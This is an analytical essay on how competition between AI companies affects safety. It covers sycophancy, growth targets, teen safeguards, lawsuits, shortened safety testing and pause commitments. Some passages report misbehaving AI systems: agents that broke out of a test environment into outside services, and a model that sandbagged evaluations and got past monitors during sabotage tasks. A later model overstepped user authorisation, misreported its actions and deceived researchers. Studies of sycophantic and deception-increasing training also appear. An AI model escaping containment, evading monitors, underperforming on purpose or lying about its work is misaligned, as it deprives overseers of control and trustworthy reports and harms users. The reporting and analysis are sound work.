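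In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when people later regret trusting an answer, but it won't help when they never find out that the answer was bad, just as a driver whose faulty car keeps passing its emissions test may be satisfied for years.

### Growth targets and "code red"

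The clearest evidence linking competition to the pursuit of user approval comes from leaked memos. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange" in a message to staff, according to employees who saw it and were cited by the *New York Times*. He said that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

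On 1 December, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The Information and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he told them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health. The *Journal* later reported that the memo also called for "better use of user signals". Those signals included one-click ratings, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. By the newspaper's account, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of using such data and could now get the growth in daily use.

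If the reports are right, pressure from Google led OpenAI to want more of a training signal that it knew to be risky. They don't establish how much weight the signal then received in training, or whether sycophancy increased. The memo also postponed advertising, which would have given OpenAI a further reason to keep people in the chat. (It began testing advertisements in February 2026.)

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not trying to hold people's attention and cared less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people had done what they came to do. During the code red, Turley said publicly that the company wanted ChatGPT to be more capable, more widely available and "even more intuitive and personal". These statements can be true alongside the target for daily users, since people who get a quick, useful answer every morning count toward it. But people who return every morning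 for reassurance also count toward it, and the total doesn't separate the two groups.

Safety work continued during the code red. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) reports that OpenAI introduced new rules for users under 18 that December, along with GPT-5.2, which it had released earlier than planned.

### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win an audience makes it less honest. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves all the competitors worse off.

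The researchers used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each audience member read two messages, commented on them and chose one.

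El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In the simpler method, a model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience had chosen. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, GPT-4o checked new messages for deception and other harmful content. The table shows the share GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

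| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign statement is populist | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Post encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Post contains disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

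The trained models beat the untrained ones in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. Nine of the ten rates in the table rose, even though the models were told to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model said a watch case was silicone, but the material was not in the product description.

Some of the increases could easily be chance. Each model wrote about 1,000 test messages per task, and Llama's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 23 to 27. Qwen's posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 to 49, an increase too large to easily attribute to chance.

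The abstract oversimplifies the tradeoff by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, when the gain came from the simpler method and the rise from text feedback. The simpler method raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Qwen's sales pitches also became more deceptive, but its sales barely rose. Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation, so a model can evidently please an audience without lying to it more.

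El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches written by Llama, and participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that people preferred the deceptive ones.

The training rewarded the audience's choice and had no separate reward for honesty. In the business plan example, *w* was 100%. OpenAI and its rivals train with several signals, so the experiment is a warning about the effects of training on approval alone. It also didn't vary the number of rivals, so it can't show that a company with more competitors would train its models this way more often.

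### Teenagers

Teenagers are difficult users for a company that wants approval, because they may dislike some of the protections that parents want. OpenAI has reported on how its models treat teenagers since August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a lab's report on a model's safety tests at release), was the company's first to include tests for users under 18. The tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, age-restricted goods, graphic violence and sexual content.

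The card reports gains on two of these subjects, but no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for the tests, so the scores don't indicate how often ChatGPT fails a teenager in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the models released that October, again has a separate section of tests for under-18s. OpenAI says its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, applies the limits for young users more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

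A more worrying result in the August card is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying subscribers, did significantly worse than the model it replaced in long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. OpenAI had also given a user trial more weight than another warning in April 2025, but then it relied on whether people liked the model, whereas this time it counted harmful answers.

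Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that the same release removed the limit on text chats for free users. OpenAI was encouraging teenagers to take breaks from long sessions while removing a limit that had interrupted some of those sessions.

On 18 August OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features it turns on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" on 7 October. The institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It is part of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families.

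ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to suggest help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought a crisis referral was necessary. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

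The institute found that some protections worked less well after the launch. It treated the launch as a natural experiment, but OpenAI had also replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, around the end of the first round of tests. Some of the decline may therefore come from the new models, particularly given Sol's worse score on self-harm. The finding about alerts doesn't depend on any comparison, so it is harder to explain away. The institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, though it says they don't influence its results.

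These findings and OpenAI's scores can both be right, because OpenAI tests a model's answers before adding other safeguards, while the institute tested the finished product, including alerts and age checks. Parents can see that a product has alerts but can't easily test whether they work. A company competing for parents' trust can therefore gain from announcing a protection before it works reliably.

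### Lawsuits and Character.AI

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Their central allegation, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. More than a dozen private suits make similar claims. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations.

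In one of the private suits, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company hurried GPT-4o's release to beat Google and later weakened its rules on suicide to keep people using ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

Character.AI depended on users' approval even more than ChatGPT did, because many of its users come for a relationship with an invented character, often as a friend or romantic partner. Families of several teenagers who had died or harmed themselves sued the company. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases without resolving who was at fault.

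The company, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will continue and the buyer will not get the accounts or data of users under 18.

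The bankruptcy may have had causes other than the market's reaction to an unsafe product. Character.AI's founders had left for Google in 2024, and general chatbots could do much of what it offered. But the case shows a weakness in using liability to address the fifth premise, that others bear part of the harm. A court can't make a company pay more than it has, so a young company with little money can gain from a risk that succeeds and leave most of the harm to others if it fails.

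### Safety changes that cost usage

Both companies have also made changes that their users disliked. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The company said this group made up less than a tenth of its users, but if it had been interested only in approval, it would have let them continue. It was under pressure to act from lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and no rival had already done the same.

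OpenAI's parental controls also followed a lawsuit. The company announced them a week after the Raine family sued, and released them in September 2025. They let a parent set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, which reduces usage by design. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, to apply the limits to people who had not given their real age. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI promised tighter limits on practical information about weapons for under-18s, and a public report on community safety in 2027.

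The changes for adults are a better test because adults choose the product for themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI began moving emotionally sensitive conversations to a more careful model partway through a chat, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. On 3 October it also changed the default model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65% to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. OpenAI then added emotional reliance on AI to the standard safety tests for future models.

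This work seems to have made ChatGPT less appealing to users. Turley's message that the safer chatbot was failing to connect with users dates from the same month. On 14 October Altman wrote that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many people with no mental health problems. He said the company had reduced the serious risks and would relax most of the restrictions, and he promised a version with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o. Within weeks of making ChatGPT safer, OpenAI was planning to win back some of the approval it had lost. Whether this meant giving up any safety depends on whether a model can be as warm as GPT-4o without being as sycophantic, and the memo and Altman's post are not enough to answer that.

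OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many people protested. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

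## Release dates and safety testing at AI labs

GPT-4o, the model that flattered ChatGPT's users in April 2025, also had a hurried launch. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety team had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

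The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days. According to its sources, a further analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's own safety report, published that August, rated persuasion a medium risk, which was low enough for release under the company's rules. The Raine family's lawsuit alleges that Altman moved the launch forward when he learned Google's date and overruled staff who wanted more time. No court has ruled on that claim, but newspapers had described the same rush a year earlier.

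AI labs also compete for investors and for the lead in research, and many politicians see them as competing on behalf of their countries. OpenAI seems to have chosen GPT-4o's launch date to compete for users. It made the model free to everyone, and the main attractions were speed and voice rather than a large gain in ability. None of the reports connects the date with a share sale or with China.

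Competition between states is harder to separate from competition for users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model, R1, that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best, and its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American download chart. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Within a week OpenAI had released a small reasoning model and Deep Research, an agent that writes reports. Politicians in Washington treated R1 as a Chinese challenge, but Altman responded by offering users more products. OpenAI had already promised the small model for January, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek sped up the schedule.

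### From six months to days

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but some of those testing o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with rivals.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so much of the testing took place before companies were competing for chatbot users. The change from GPT-4 to o3 is therefore the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison, and it supports the crowding-out argument. But other things had changed too. OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests, and o3 built on models it had already examined. Automated tests can cover many cases quickly. OpenAI's *Safety overview*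 (2026), for example, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks that compared its newest model with the previous one.

Automated tests are less useful for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. One person who tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. If testers have the same chance of finding a given danger every day, and take 60 days on average to find it, they will find it 95% of the time in six months of testing and 11% in a week. If automation makes them ten times as fast, they will find it in a week 69% of the time.

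### Late and missing system cards

| Model | Released | System card or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12 weeks later |
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | 3 weeks later |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3 weeks later |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | 6 weeks later |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Same day |

Google explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still an experimental release, although anyone could use it. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it was not a frontier model. When a card is late, people start using a model before outsiders can judge how safe it is. This brings the third premise of the crowding-out argument, that users cannot see safety, closer to true. A late card doesn't prove that the testing was short, since a lab may finish its tests and write them up afterwards.

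AI labs' prompt publication of safety reports in 2026 is weak evidence that competition has improved reporting. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model, so they may be publishing promptly because they have to.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2025 the company added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. It reasoned that its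 own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger once a rival has released such a system.

That is true if attackers can do the same things with the rival's model as with OpenAI's. It is less true if OpenAI's model is better or easier to use. The clause might even discourage a rival from skipping safety tests. In the earlier example of two firms and three months of testing, a firm that ships untested while its rival tests earns 70, compared with 50 if both test. If it expects the rival to respond by shipping untested too, it can expect to earn closer to 40, so it does better to test. Shops that promise to match any competitor's price discourage price cuts in the same way. But the clause won't deter a lab that doesn't care how OpenAI responds, and that lab could then lead several more careful companies to lower their standards.

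Anthropic's change went further. Its original 2023 policy promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of ambitious but nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, review by outside experts. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

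Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the policy's warning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This argument concerns the lead in research, not users. Investors may also have mattered, since Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a $380 billion valuation, but there is no evidence that they asked for the change.

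### Pausing alone and pausing together

An example with invented numbers can test Anthropic's reasoning. Labs A and B can each pause training or continue. Each earns 10 if they make the same choice, but if only one continues, it takes 6 of the other's 10. Accidents cost each lab 8 if both continue, 5 if only one does, and nothing if both pause. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B continues |
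|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A continues** | 11, −1 | 2, 2 |

This is another prisoners' dilemma. Both labs continue and get a payoff of 2 each, although each would have got 10 if both had paused. Kaplan's point holds here, because Anthropic would be worse off if it promised to pause alone. But its pause would still make the world safer, since accidents would reduce each lab's payoff by 5 instead of 8.

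In its policy, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that pausing alone could make the world more dangerous, because less careful labs would set the pace. For this to hold in the example, the loss from accidents must be greater than 8 when only the careless lab continues. If B is the careless lab and the loss is 9, B would get 16 − 9 = 7 by continuing alone, which is less than the 10 it gets from a joint pause. B would then have no reason to break an agreement to pause, provided it accepted that its own carelessness was so dangerous.

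A, the careful lab, might be the one to break a joint pause. If accidents reduce its payoff by only 4 when it continues while B pauses, it gets 12. Most labs probably think of themselves as the careful one, so each may believe the world would be safer if it kept going. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason to seek a joint pause and to have somebody check that the labs observe it. Whether it also justifies carrying on without one depends on how much danger Anthropic itself adds, which is hard for outsiders to judge and tempting for Anthropic to underestimate.

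### OpenAI slows Astra

OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its work in the summer of 2026. That July, its agents had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

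| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its next model, Astra, may have critical cyber capabilities |
| 14 August | Anthropic says that its own safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large training run |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
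| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again, then drops GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

A model reaches the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points out that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards.

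OpenAI has not published its original planned release date for Astra. If the model was not due before 7 August, the delay was less than four weeks. The research programme lost more time, because OpenAI held back some larger training runs for later versions of Astra after the two-week pause ended. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

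There is little sign that OpenAI lost users because of the delay. Eight days after the launch, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing ones were using Astra so heavily. A company short of computing power has less to lose by launching late, because it could not have served many more customers.

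OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it did. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that Anthropic said following the safeguards in its own 186-page report would be enough. Forkast notes, however, that Anthropic had tightened the biology safeguards on its Fable 5 model in the week OpenAI slowed Astra. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. Even so, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled between July and September relative to OpenAI and others, partly because people disliked several of its models and Astra was impressive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter.

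OpenAI's experience therefore suggests that a lab can pause alone for a few weeks without falling behind, but it does not show that a lab could do so for six months.

OpenAI seems to have used the extra weeks for substantial safety work. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so part of the burden fell on users, as the second premise predicts.

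But OpenAI also released Astra with a serious known weakness. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI called this decline in monitorability serious and said that fixing it was a research priority. OpenAI released Astra before fixing the problem, arguing that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break the rules.

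### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

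Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it truthfully described what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, adds that the model reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

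The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the old one. In the meantime, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic used part of that time to prepare its share sale, and by November its Claude Fable 5.2 was the model that OpenAI wanted to beat. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as 5.5 points better than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also priced the new model 20% below GPT-6 Astra.

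According to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, some early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing its tasks. OpenAI thought some of them had missed its last-minute improvements. That may be a fair answer, but late changes also create a problem for safety testing. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI sometimes ran its safety tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released.

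Outside researchers welcomed the cancellation but did not want to rely on such decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight, because outsiders can't tell how the company reached its decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

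### Was it the break-in?

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own documents suggest the break-in mattered a great deal. Two weeks after the briefing, the company wrote that it had paused training after the break-in to make its research systems more secure. On 28 July, according to Forkast, Altman talked publicly about pacing AI development. This was after the break-in but before the finding about Astra's cyber capabilities.

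The fault that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that the break-in mattered more than general caution. In August the company had released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. In September it refused to release Astra, which overstepped its permissions as the agents had done at Hugging Face. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that three days before that decision, OpenAI disclosed that other agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, and hours later it paused training for the second time in three months.

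The break-in can't explain everything, because OpenAI had delayed a model for safety before. In July 2025 it postponed, for the second time in four weeks, an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anybody can download and run. OpenAI said that once the weights were public, "they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Particle News notes that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced a competing model that week. OpenAI still waited until August. The fourth premise, that faults can be fixed later, does not hold for a downloadable model, and OpenAI acted as if it knew that.

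Politicians and staff were also pressing for caution. Members of Congress introduced a bill in July that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut their models down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The White House was preparing a voluntary review of new models. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Labs compete for researchers as well as users, and in this case the competition for researchers probably favoured safety.

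Customers may also have had some influence. People who give an agent access to their files and email have good reason to avoid one that exceeds their instructions and misreports what it did. But OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it, and neither Jain's explanation nor the company's earlier statements mention lost sales. The break-in better explains when OpenAI became cautious and what it became cautious about. Competition for users may help explain why each delay lasted only weeks.

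### The proposal to slow down together

At a staff meeting in the second week of September 2026, Altman said OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs, according to a Bloomberg report that Siddiqui summarises. He admitted agreement would be difficult because competitors might refuse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called in August for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries". The frontier companies had by then signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier, and Anthropic had called for a global pause in a blog post in June.

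All the labs can favour a joint slowdown while none slows down for long alone. In the payoff table, for example, both labs prefer a joint pause to a race. A joint slowdown is difficult to arrange because each lab needs a way to check what the others are training, and Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* adds that any agreement could face antitrust challenges.

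Competition between states was another obstacle. In late September President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers, but afterwards told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". He said America was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. His argument about countries has the same form as Anthropic's argument about companies. It also gives American labs a reason to doubt that their government would enforce a pause.

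### Anthropic's prospectus

Companies must tell investors about serious risks before selling them shares, so a prospectus can be more candid than an advertisement. Anthropic and OpenAI had been competing to go public first since at least June, when Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's confidential filing as a signal that it intended to list before OpenAI. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. In it, the company warns that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

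Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and found that Anthropic will not carry out the Pacing the Frontier proposals on slowing down by itself. It is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but the other proposals have to apply across the industry. Anthropic also tells investors that its plan depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Mowshowitz thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look more like a normal business.

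Shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to hurry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a special share. Anthropic's leaders would therefore have more freedom than those of most listed companies to slow down even if competitors did not.

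Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A company that has promised to spend that much needs its sales to keep growing quickly, whoever controls the votes. Competition for users and for the lead in research can therefore limit Anthropic's choices even if no investor ever asks it to skip a safety test.

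## Do customers reward safer AI

A company like Anthropic, which needs its sales to grow quickly, has a commercial reason to make its AI safer if customers prefer safer AI. But customers can reward safety only if they can see it, know whom to blame for a failure, and have a safer product they are able to switch to.

People who use AI assistants can switch fairly easily. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both. They can switch by opening a different app, though they leave behind the saved conversations and preferences that made their usual assistant more helpful.

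Judging how safe an assistant is seems much harder. About 60% of the people in Zou's survey didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained models on their conversations, even though they could have looked it up. Finding out how often a model gives dangerous advice takes far more work.

Users do have opinions about which companies to trust. Among the 592 people who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for only 7%. Claude's share was 33% for coding, which suggests that people choose an assistant mostly for what it does well. Trust may also come from use. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who had heard of it and didn't use it. (Or perhaps people who already trusted Anthropic were more likely to try Claude. A single survey can't tell.)

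### Worried people who keep using AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled between April 2025 and August 2026, to over 1 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of that company by the research firm Sacra. The user figures are worldwide and the poll is American, so the comparison is loose.

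Worrying about AI is consistent with using it. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast can't slow it down by giving up ChatGPT, and she would lose a useful tool. The poll is therefore better evidence of demand for regulation than of demand for a safer assistant.

Privacy is a fairer test, because users can protect their own data. More than 80% of the people in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap among 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive.

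Lack of information may explain part of the gap. Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had used, such as temporary chats or deleting their history. People who knew whether their assistant trained on conversations had used 0.34 more measures than similar people who didn't know. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures. But using the measures could also be how people learn the policy, since someone looking for privacy settings is likely to come across it.

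### What people say they would pay

Zou also ran an experiment in which each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither. The plans varied randomly in price and in whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou then calculated the price difference that would cancel out each feature.

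Avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month, more than half the $20 price of a Claude Pro subscription, and this rose to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth only $2.97.

Nobody in the experiment had to pay, so these figures are probably too high. Fewer than 0.03% of Amazon's customers used its free option for keeping Alexa recordings at home. Zou's estimates also exclude the choices in which people wanted neither plan. They cover only privacy, so they don't show how much more people would pay for an assistant that encourages a delusion once in a million conversations rather than once in 10,000.

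Studies of health chatbots come closer to testing whether customers value safety, because wrong answers can hurt people. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, ran a choice experiment and concluded that, to attract users, such chatbots should be accurate and free of charge. Whether the chatbot collected background information made no significant difference. The accuracy result is encouraging, but an experimenter can tell people how accurate each option is, while a company's claim about its own chatbot is much harder to check.

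Trust in AI may affect customers' willingness to pay more than concern about privacy does. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of AI agents for everyday life and work, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for an agent. Concern about privacy had no significant effect on whether people would pay, though among those willing to make a one-off payment, people with greater concern offered somewhat more. A company can therefore gain customers by raising trust, whether or not its product deserves it.

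### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest visible movement of users between AI companies began on 27 February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and the company lost its Pentagon contract. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

The next day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app almost four times as often as the day before, a rise of 295%, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775%. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives the changes in American downloads, measured by the data firm Sensor Tower:

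| Change from the day before | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +37% | +51% | not given |
| ChatGPT | not given | −13% | −5% |

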